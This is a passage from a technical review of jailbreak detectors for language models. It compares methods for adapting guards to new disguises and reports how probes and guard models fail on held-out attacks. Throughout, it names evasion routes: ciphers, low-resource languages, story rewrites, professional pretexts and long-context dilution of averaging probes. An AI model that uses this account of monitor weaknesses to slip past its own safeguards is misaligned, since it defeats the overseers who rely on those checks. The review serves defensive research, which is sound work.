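where r is the number of directions in which the attacks vary within the 256-dimensional space, ε is the tolerated error in the score, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and C is an unknown constant. If the attacks vary in only two directions, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 44C. To match the observed 5 to 15 examples, C would have to be between about 0.1 and 0.3, and the experiments don't measure it. The proof is also only a sketch. One of its steps bounds the error in a cluster's average by a quantity that grows with all 256 dimensions, and the final formula leaves that growth out. The idea that few directions mean few examples is plausible, but I wouldn't use the formula to choose the size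 of a support set.

### Examples in the guard's prompt

An operator can adapt a guard model to a new disguise by putting the support set in its input. The guard receives its instructions, then several prompts in the new disguise with their correct labels, then the prompt to judge. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the guard's weights unchanged, and removing the examples undoes the adaptation.

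Any sufficiently capable language model can do this to some extent without special training. A guard such as Llama Guard may be worse at it than expected for its size, because its fine-tuning trained it to judge a prompt placed inside a fixed set of instructions and didn't train it to change its verdict based on labelled examples.

Meta-training would teach a detector to adapt to a new disguise from labelled examples in its context. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis, Zettlemoyer and Hajishirzi, 2022) trains a language model for this kind of in-context learning on a large collection of existing language tasks. For a detector, each training item would be a sequence of labelled prompts from one disguise family, followed by one more prompt from the same family. The trainer would compute the loss on the last label only and update the weights by gradient descent, then move to an item from another family. After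 training, the weights would stay fixed, and the detector would classify a prompt from a new family using labelled examples placed before it.

A meta-trained detector and a prompted, untrained guard read the same examples when used, but they differ in their training before the new disguise appeared. RapidResponseBench, a 2024 benchmark for defences that learn from a few jailbreaks, includes an untrained guard of this kind and a classifier on fixed embeddings.

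Meta-training might not teach a guard to adapt from examples, however. The right verdict on a request is the same in every disguise family, so a guard that can read all the training disguises can predict the last label without using the examples. Training then rewards better general detection, as joint training would, and gives the guard little practice in adapting. The examples matter during training only if some prompts are hard to judge without them.

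*ShieldLearner* (Ni, Wang and Wang, 2025) provides some evidence on the untrained version, because it includes a defence that puts example jailbreaks into the model's prompt. With GPT-4o, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 84.5% to 42.4% on 483 jailbreaks chosen for their well-hidden intent, but raised the false-positive rate on 210 harmless prompts from 18.1% to 27.1%. The test didn't match the examples to a new disguise family, so it probably understates what well-chosen examples could do. The rise in false positives is consistent with the prototype example, in which harmful examples without suitable harmless ones make a detector too suspicious.

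In-context adaptation also slows the guard on every prompt. A role-play template can be hundreds of words long, so putting ten of them in the guard's input could make it many times longer than the prompt to be judged. A LoRA correction takes longer to produce, but an operator can merge it into the weights, and the guard then runs as fast as before.

### Stored patterns

*ShieldLearner* keeps a larger store of attack patterns and shows the model only the relevant entries. A language model reads known jailbreaks and writes an entry for each useful pattern, with the type of attack, an explanation and a typical example. A second call to the model checks each entry before the system stores it. When a new prompt arrives, the system searches by meaning and keywords for up to five similar entries, which the model uses to judge the prompt.

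The system also has a list of general rules for analysing prompts. When a jailbreak gets through, the model adds or changes a rule and tries again. If the change stops the attack, the system keeps it. The model also writes harder variants of jailbreaks that the system already catches, and learns from the variants that succeed. Ni and colleagues built the pattern store from 858 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts, and refined the rules on 100 jailbreaks selected by hand.

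With GPT-4o, the complete system let through 11.8% of the 483 hard jailbreaks and flagged 11.6% of the harmless prompts. The best competing defence let through 39.8% and flagged 17.6%. Without the stored patterns, the system let through 16.8% and flagged 27.6%. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped mostly by reducing false positives, which Ni and colleagues attribute to the harmless examples among the retrieved patterns.

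The rules showed the opposite trend. As the number of jailbreaks used to write them grew from 10 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 14.3% against GPT-4o and from 58.9% to 26.7% against GPT-3.5. But the false-positive rate rose, from 20.5% to 30.5% for GPT-3.5. Ni and colleagues suspected overfitting to harmful prompts, so they included harmless ones when building the pattern store.

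These figures don't measure adaptation to a new disguise family. The hard test prompts came from two public collections, WildJailbreak and JailbreakV, that also supplied training prompts, so many of the test techniques were probably familiar. After learning rules from 10 examples, which is the range that matters for a quick response, the system still let through well over half of the hard jailbreaks. No part of the system is meta-trained, despite a component called the "meta-analysis framework". GPT-4o keeps the weights OpenAI released, and its ability to use the patterns comes from its general training.

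### Written policies

An operator could also give the guard a written description of a new disguise. The closest tested system is *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), which uses a safety policy supplied at run time. It evaluates a model's responses rather than the prompts. For each response, it retrieves the most relevant passages of the policy. One instance of a language model then writes an argument that the response is dangerous, another writes a defense of it, and after two rounds a third scores the threat. Replacing the policy document changes the rules without training.

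To test this, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90% correctly, as did a model trained specifically to follow written policies. CourtGuard's underlying model, used as a simple judge, classified 86% correctly. The full procedure's gain over the underlying model was therefore four edits, too few to confidently distinguish from chance.

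Adapting to a new policy also differs from adapting to a new disguise, because a policy changes which content is forbidden and a disguise hides the content. A written description of the disguise could plausibly help with a role-play template, where the guard can read the text but needs to know how to interpret it. It would help less with a cipher that the guard can't decode even with a perfect explanation. Judging the response avoids part of this difficulty, since the response may be in plain language, but the main model has to generate it first. The debate also adds delay, and Suleymanov and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes failed to produce output in the required format.

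### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. For a detector, it could take a description of a new disguise, or a support set, and return a LoRA correction in a single pass. If z is the description or the examples, the corrected matrix is

W_new = W + A(z)B(z),

where the hypernetwork computes A(z) and B(z). The detector's effective weights do change here, so this is a middle case. The operator runs no gradient descent for the new family, though, because all the training went into the hypernetwork beforehand.

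The size of a hypernetwork's output is a practical obstacle. *DecipherGuard*'s correction has about 4 million numbers, so a hypernetwork that produced each one separately from a final layer of 512 values would need about 2 billion weights for that step alone. Designers therefore generate the weights in pieces or reuse one set of generated weights in several layers.

Two papers from July 2026 apply hypernetworks to safety, but neither adapts to disguises. The hypernetwork in *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) turns each written safety policy into an embedding, combines the embeddings of the policies that are switched on, and produces one LoRA correction that every layer of the main model shares. This correction changes how the main model reasons and answers, and there is no separate detector.

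With all policies on, the share of safe responses from a 7-billion-weight model rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. Putting the policies into the prompt instead gave 93.6% and used an average of 2,082 tokens (word fragments) per query, against 577 with the generated correction. Pathmanathan and Huang also tested combinations absent from training by switching off two of three policies at once. With misinformation and privacy off, the 7-billion-weight model's explicit reasoning about those policies fell by 77% and 52%, and its reasoning about the third hardly changed. The separation was less clean with another pair off, as reasoning about the remaining policy shifted by 34%. The hypernetwork had seen every individual policy in training, so this is evidence that it can recombine known policies. A new disguise family would be more like a policy it had never seen.

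The other paper, *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a meta-trained detector. It addresses the problem that fine-tuning a language model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals. It uses a hypernetwork to generate a separate prompt classifier for each fine-tuned model. The operator runs 50 prompts from the fine-tuned model's field through that model and averages the activations at every layer. The hypernetwork uses these averages to produce the weights of the classifier, a small side network that determines from the model's activations whether to refuse a prompt. The operator needs no harmful examples or labels at this stage.

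This is a form of meta-learning in which each fine-tuned model is a task. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 22 datasets and trained a side network for each model. They trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the 22 and tested it on the other four, using three different splits. Fine-tuning had raised the held-out models' average rate of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the benchmark and the base model. The generated classifiers reduced the rate to below 1% for every model. Accuracy on the models' ordinary tasks fell by less than one percentage point on average, but by 3.5 points on one of the 12 held-out datasets for Llama.

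The harmful prompts in these tests were undisguised requests, and the classifiers had to handle a new model rather than a new kind of prompt. It's also unclear how much the hypernetwork contributed. A side network generated for one version of a model worked unchanged on another version with a different kind of fine-tuning. Perhaps a single side network, trained once on all 18 models, would do nearly as well on the held-out ones. The main comparisons don't test this, because they are with Llama Guard 4 and with a method that repairs the fine-tuned model directly.

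For disguises, the support set would replace the 50 calibration prompts, and training would require a trained classifier or correction as the target for each known family. The number of families could be a serious limit. HyperSafe's performance held up when Aliev and colleagues removed up to four of its training datasets, but dropped sharply when they removed more. Fine-tuned copies of one model also probably have more in common than a cipher and a role-play template do.

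## How well do ordinarily trained detectors recognise disguises they have not seen?

Meta-training a detector is worthwhile only if an ordinarily trained one performs poorly on new disguises. Most published scores don't measure this, because the test prompts use the same disguises as the training prompts. A few recent studies have tested detectors on unfamiliar material without designing them for unseen attacks or giving them any examples after training. The results range from almost no loss in performance to missing nearly every attack.

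### Random splits and held-out families

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle all the labelled prompts, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. With ten disguise families of 100 prompts each, about 80 prompts from every family end up in the training set. Even a family of five prompts has only a 1 in 3,000 chance of landing entirely in the test set. A random split therefore measures how well the detector recognises new prompts in disguises it was trained on. Cross-validation, which divides the shuffled prompts into several parts and tests on each part in turn, gives a steadier estimate of the same ability.

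A leave-one-family-out test sorts the prompts by family before splitting them. For each family k, the tester trains a fresh detector on all the other families and computes

score_k = M(f₋ₖ; D_k),

where f₋ₖ is the detector trained without family k, D_k is the set of test prompts from that family, and M is a measure such as recall. Ten families need ten training runs. They also give ten scores, and the lowest of these may matter more than the average, since an attacker can choose the disguise.

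*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. In the random-split test, which was repeated 30 times, the best detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. It had an AUROC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks. A much simpler detector, a set of decision trees that used only word frequencies, missed 4.2%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to detect most of these jailbreaks, many of which mention OpenAI, ethics or "DAN", a popular jailbreak persona.

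For the held-out test, Hawkins and colleagues used only BERT and left out each of five types of jailbreak in turn.

| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 4% | 0.99 |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 0% | 1.00 |
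| Simulated jailbreaking | Tells the model to act as if already jailbroken | 4% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | Gives moral reasons for breaking the rules | 8% | 0.99 |

The average miss rate was 3.2%, about twice that of the random split but still low. Ethical appeal was the hardest type to detect, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to its being the least like the others. The detector tested on role-play had a different handicap, because role-play is the most common type and leaving it out removed the most training data.

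These results are probably too optimistic about new disguises. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking all belong to a broader group, "privilege escalation", so whenever one of them was left out, two closely related types stayed in the training set. A set of BERT classifiers with an accuracy somewhat above 80% assigned types to the prompts that nobody had labelled by hand, so some examples of each held-out type probably remained in training. All but 78 of the jailbreaks came from a single collection. The study also excluded random-looking strings and languages other than English, so it offers no evidence about ciphers or rare languages.

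### Held-out datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* changes the source of the prompts as well. Its leave-one-dataset-out test follows the same procedure but leaves out a whole published dataset each time instead of a disguise family. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts in 17 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The detector is a linear probe on a language model's activations.

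| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranks incorrectly rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. All four probes looked almost perfect under cross-validation, so it didn't reveal that the two Qwen probes would do much worse than the others. More capacity didn't obviously help. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.910 on held-out datasets, and on Llama 3.1 8B a small neural network reached 0.841, worse than the linear probe.

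The AUROC gap may be slightly misleading, because the held-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison between a probe trained on the same source and one that was not. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, and from 99.5% to 79.4% on the password attacks. On another mixed dataset, SafeGuard, it hardly changed (97.9% and 96.7%).

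The probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 78.6% of WildJailbreak, a mostly malicious dataset full of role-play, and caught 55.8% of a multilingual set of jailbreaks. The BERT detector caught at least 92% of every held-out type. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors and thresholds, but it suggests that the BERT result was partly due to the training and test prompts coming from the same source.

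However, a held-out dataset differs from the training datasets in more than disguise. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests without jailbreak wrappers, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. Topic, wording and format can evidently matter as much as disguise. A held-out dataset may also share disguises with the training datasets, which makes the test too easy. A leave-one-dataset-out score is therefore a better guide to performance on unfamiliar traffic than a score from a random split, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a new disguise.

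The study also left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out, but accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The small drop for jailbreaks is weak evidence that the probe can recognise unfamiliar ones. The category contained just two datasets, and several of the mixed datasets also include jailbreaks and role-play, so the probe had probably still trained on similar prompts.

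### Dataset shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. One harmless dataset consists of emails from the company Enron. A detector can classify all of them correctly by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless, but it can then also classify an attack written as an email as harmless.

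The information needed for such shortcuts is easy to find. A linear classifier could tell from the same activations which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, while always guessing the largest dataset would give about 14%. To look for shortcuts in the detector itself, *When Benchmarks Lie* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

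r_j = minimum over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j.

A value near 1 means that no single dataset was responsible for the feature's weight. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one particular dataset was absent. If features with values below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 were for Gemma. This cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share of shortcuts for Llama from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a check based only on that difference would have misclassified them as real signs of an attack.

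Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so this test did not show that shortcuts cause the gap. Other features probably carry the same information. A stronger intervention, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the datasets, lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effects on some individual datasets were much larger. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on attacks that come through a tool's output. Some of the information that distinguishes the datasets also distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, so removing all of it can lower accuracy.

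This was one of seven standard remedies in the study, the best of which raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Another was domain-adversarial training, which rewards the detector for using features that don't let a second classifier identify the dataset. It gained 0.4 points, with unstable results on individual datasets. Several of the remedies have the same purpose as MLDG, the form of meta-learning that prepares a detector for families it has no examples of. MLDG was not among the seven, but their small gains are a reason to expect little from it until somebody tests it. These results are much weaker evidence about MAML and Reptile, which get examples of the new family.

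Balanced datasets would remove the easiest shortcuts, but they would not close the gap between cross-validated and held-out accuracy. That gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain reasonable proportions of both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Newly written prompts

Outsiders usually can't retrain a guard model with a chosen dataset left out, but they can test it on new prompts they write themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts give a harmful request a respectable pretext, such as academic research or a company's security audit. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

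Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the published set contains 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while the new set contains 10 and 135. A guard that rarely flags anything will look much worse on the new set even if it recognises harmful prompts equally well in both. Recall on each set can be calculated from Young's totals to within a few points. The table gives ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts a guard classified correctly.

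| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

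The fall for Qwen3Guard is real, but Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy although its recall hardly changed. Young's conclusion that every model degrades substantially on new prompts is therefore too strong. The three guards that did best on published attacks had the large losses.

One explanation for those losses is contamination: the guards may have trained on the published test prompts or close copies of them. This is quite possible, since some of the collections date from 2022 and 2023, but Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. Another explanation is overfitting in a looser sense, where a guard has learned the style of well-known jailbreaks, with their personas and declared absence of rules, without memorising any particular prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% under seven different sets of instructions, which Young takes as a sign that it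 understands harmful content. But all seven runs used the same 1,445 prompts, so the result is equally compatible with memorisation.

The new prompts may also be harder, and some of their labels are doubtful. The guards made errors on 96.8% of the prompts with a business pretext and 76.6% of those with a research pretext. Young's published examples of the research type include a request to describe how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. The examples of "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix. Nearly all the errors in both of these categories counted as missed harmful prompts, yet many people would call these two prompts safe. Young reports close agreement between annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the labels consistently, but not that a guard should block such questions.

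Difficulty and labelling probably account for a good part of the fall, though the data can't show how much. A cleaner experiment would use new prompts written in the style of the old ones. If recall stayed high, memorisation of individual prompts would be an unlikely cause. Under all three explanations, a guard's score on famous jailbreaks gives a defender little evidence of whether it will catch a request that comes with a plausible professional reason.

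### Longer inputs, conversations and stories

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, it's hard to tell exactly what changed between training and test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several changes separately in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. Except in the column on harmless prompts, the table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed.

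| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Maximum over single tokens (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 |
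| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Length hurt detection the most. The long attacks hide a short request in a huge amount of ordinary program code, and the comparable harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score +5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone would average +5, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it would average −0.9993, almost the same as the code alone.

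An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This reduces how much the surrounding code dilutes the request, but does not eliminate the dilution. Even if each token of the request has 1,000 times the weight of a token of code, the request makes up only about 10% of the total weight, and the score is still negative, at about −0.4.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that take the highest score anywhere in the prompt, since ordinary text can't dilute a maximum. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, any one token scored too high can cause a false alarm, and one version flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. The version they selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the influence of an isolated odd token, while a harmful phrase still scores highly. The selected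 version missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much training compute. Both repairs depended on knowing that long inputs were the problem. The decoding step in *DecipherGuard* also depends on prior knowledge, because it restores text only from the encodings its designers expected. Nobody has this kind of knowledge when a detector first encounters a new disguise.

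The last two columns of the table are closer to the question of disguises. For the known jailbreaks, Kramár and colleagues applied a list of public techniques to the short attack prompts. The probes had not trained on these jailbreaks, yet the selected probe missed only 2.4% of them, against 8.6% of the undisguised short attacks. The wrapper itself probably raised the score, since it would be odd for a disguise to make harmful content easier to recognise. The test did not include harmless requests in the same wrappers, which would have shown whether this was the case.

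Attacks disguised as stories were much harder to detect, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story containing the request, and an automatic check confirmed that the rewritten prompt still produced a harmful answer. No architecture detected these attacks well without raising an unacceptable number of false alarms elsewhere. Multi-turn attacks were also difficult. The probe missed 26.3% of them, even though the training data included such conversations.

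Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed about half as many of both the stories and the multi-turn attacks as the selected probe did. However, it costs far more to run, and it flagged 14.1% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Using the judge only for the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

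### What has to carry over

One recent detector, AdvGuard, seems to recognise unseen attack families as well as familiar ones. It detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. Attackers often send many variations of a question to do this. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean recall of 99.98% in a leave-one-family-out test, with no false positives.

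AdvGuard first checks each query with a text classifier. It also links each query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough. When an attacker keeps rewording a query, the versions form a cluster. If a cluster has at least 30 queries and its total similarity is unusually high, a small neural network classifies it as an attack or not, using only the strengths and arrangement of the links and not the words of the queries. An attack family the network has not seen therefore produces a similar pattern of links, as long as the attacker still repeats and rewords queries.

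In the same study, detection from text alone transferred less evenly. PromptGuard, an existing classifier that judges one query at a time, caught between 91% and 97% of the queries from two of the attack methods, but only about 35% of those from LeakAgent, which trains a model to generate attacks. The 99.98% figure also calls for some caution. In ordinary tests, which mixed attacks with harmless traffic, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.1% to 100% and its false-positive rate reached 3.4%. Attacks from an unseen family should not be easier to detect than attacks from a known one, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other respect.

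Disguised harmful requests have no such common signature. All of AdvGuard's attack families aim to extract the system prompt, whereas harmful requests range from fraud to weapons. A finished jailbreak template can also succeed on the first attempt, leaving no cluster of attempts to detect. Nayan and colleagues explicitly say that AdvGuard is not meant for general jailbreak detection. A similar method might catch a program that refines a jailbreak over dozens of attempts in one session, but it would miss a person who copies the finished jailbreak.

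Without a pattern across queries, a detector has to rely on the prompt itself, and what it has learned can carry over in two ways. First, the new disguise may share surface features with the old ones, such as the vocabulary of jailbreak personas. Relying on these features can give high recall with very little computation, but only for disguises that have them. Perplexity filters are an extreme case, since they flag text to which a language model assigns low probability and so miss harmful requests disguised as fluent stories. *SoK*, the survey of guardrails by Wang and colleagues, notes that they work only against attacks that append unreadable strings.

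The other possibility is that the detector recognises the harmful intent under the new disguise. This should transfer to more disguises and produce fewer false alarms, but the detector has to be able to read the disguised text. Detectors can read stories and professional pretexts, so the high miss rates on them suggest that detectors have difficulty judging intent, which better training might reduce.

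A tester again needs harmless prompts in the held-out disguise to tell the two apart. Of the tests here, the one on long prompts for Gemini comes closest, because most of the probes were trained on neither long attacks nor long harmless prompts. But length is a much simpler change than a new cipher or story.

If a cipher shares no surface features with known disguises and the detector can't read it, the detector can't recognise it by either route. Adding more families of disguise to the training set helps only if one of them resembles the new cipher or teaches the detector to decode it.

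## What can be caught before any example of a new disguise exists?

Researchers have built several detectors for attacks they have no examples of. Some turn the prompt back into plain text before judging it, and others read the activations of the model they protect. One method only raises an alarm when the attacks change, and Anthropic's classifiers check the protected model's answer as well as the prompt. The better these methods work, the less a meta-trained detector could add, because it needs a few labelled prompts before it can adapt to a new disguise.

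### Undoing the disguise

DecipherGuard, by Yang and colleagues, adds a decoding step and a LoRA correction to Llama Guard 3 (released in 2024). It has decoders for Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu. The decoding step leaves ordinary English prompts unchanged.

| Disguise | Caught by Llama Guard 3 alone | Caught by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
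| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

The right-hand column overstates the effect of decoding alone, because the LoRA training included prompts in all three disguises. The version without LoRA gives a better estimate. It raised recall over all ten techniques from 57.65% to 76.23%. If decoding made no difference to the other seven techniques, average recall on these three disguises must have risen from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard caught 81.64% of the same requests in plain English, so decoding recovered most of the recall lost to the disguises, without any training on disguised prompts.

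The plain-English figure is also roughly the most that decoding can achieve, since a perfect decoder only recovers the original request. Decoding should cause few extra false alarms, because it turns a harmless Base64 request into an ordinary harmless request, and the guard never has to learn what harmless Base64 looks like. The experiment did not test this, as it included no disguised harmless prompts.

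The method fails when it has no decoder for the disguise. If a cipher replaces letters in an irregular way, none of the Caesar shifts produces English. A request in Swahili isn't decoded either, because the algorithm translates only Zulu and treats text in any other language as a possible Caesar cipher. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when every shift fails. Presumably the guard receives the text unchanged and has to classify it by its appearance. Stories and role-play templates are already in English, so there is nothing to decode.

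An operator who recognises a new encoding can add a decoder for it without collecting any labelled prompts. This is probably the easiest way to adapt to a simple cipher, and a meta-trained detector would have to compete with it. The three decoders added only 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's 333, nearly all of it for the Caesar shifts. These are medians, and most of the test prompts were not in Zulu, so the figures probably leave out translation time.

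### Signals in the protected model

Since the main model has to understand a disguised request, its activations may contain a sign of harmful content even when a separate guard can't read the prompt. The difficulty is finding that sign without training on any jailbreaks.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, trained a detector only on harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, then tested it on jailbreaks. Their detector reads the fourth layer of the protected model. Most probes use a layer's hidden state, which is its output. Lin and colleagues instead use two sets of numbers from the middle of the layer's calculation:

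h = c × g,

where c and g are long lists computed from the same input, and the layer multiplies them entry by entry. They call c the context features and g the gating features. A gate close to zero suppresses the matching entry of c. Suppose one entry of c is 5 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. If its gate is 0.01, the products are 0.05 and 0.01, and a clear difference has nearly disappeared.

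This seems to happen in Llama 3. Lin and colleagues looked for entries where harmful prompts differed from harmless ones but resembled jailbreaks. They found many in c and in g, but the two sets overlapped no more than expected by chance. An informative entry in one list is therefore often multiplied by an uninformative entry in the other, and the product loses much of the signal. The detector avoids this by training one classifier on c and another on g and averaging their outputs.

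It also gives less weight to tokens whose features are far from both the average for harmless training prompts and the average for harmful ones, so that a long wrapper doesn't dilute a short request. The following table gives the accuracy on one dataset, AdvBench, as Lin and colleagues added these steps. The protected model was Llama 3 8B, from 2024. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack search automatically for wording that makes a model comply, and CodeChameleon puts an encrypted request inside a programming task.

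| Features | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, first layer | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| Hidden state, fourth layer | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
| Context and gating features, fourth layer | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| The same, with weighted tokens | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

About half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Over three datasets and the three attacks, the full detector averaged 96.3% on Llama 3 and, on two models from 2023, 94.4% (Mistral 7B) and 90.0% (Vicuna 7B). The best competing detector reached 75.8%, 55.6% and 79.5%, respectively. Some competitors were at a disadvantage because they normally use jailbreaks to set their thresholds, and the training data contained none.

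In the CodeChameleon column, even the first layer's hidden state gave 75.5%, though a model is unlikely to have decrypted a request by its fourth layer, let alone its first. The detector probably responds to the unusual wrapper, which happens to fall on the harmful side of a boundary it learned from plain text. Lin and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and topic, but they left the harmless ones undisguised. Testing the detector on harmless requests inside the CodeChameleon wrapper would settle whether it is responding to the wrapper.

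The detector also flags too many harmless prompts to be suitable for general use. For Llama 3, the accuracy and F1 scores imply a recall of about 100% on both XSTest and StrongREJECT, with false-positive rates of about 8% and 11% respectively. These harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

The design may not suit every kind of disguise either. The weighting could suppress a request written in cipher, because the request itself consists of unusual tokens, and it has little to suppress in a fluent story, which contains few of them. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but Lin and colleagues used AutoDAN prompts to choose the fourth layer, so AutoDAN was not a completely unseen attack.

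### A prompt's path through the layers

A detector that reads one layer works only if the sign of harm appears in that layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues follow a prompt through all the layers in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). They argue that a jailbreak resembles harmful prompts in some layers and harmless ones in others, because it has to combine a harmful request with a wrapper that makes the model comply. On average, the jailbreaks they plotted were closest to harmful prompts in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones in later layers.

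The MTK detector stores the language model's activations at every layer for 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts.

1. At each layer, sort the 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new one.
2. Find the ten nearest harmless prompts and average their positions in the sorted list.
3. Put these averages, one per layer, into a list that describes the prompt's path.
4. Compare the path with those of known harmless prompts, and flag it if it is too unusual.

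If the ten nearest stored prompts are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts are at positions 31 to 40 and the average is 35.5. An ordinary question should stay near 5.5 in every layer, while a jailbreak may rise to 35.5 in the middle layers and then fall again. Positions are also easier to compare across layers and models than raw distances, because the scale of the activations varies.

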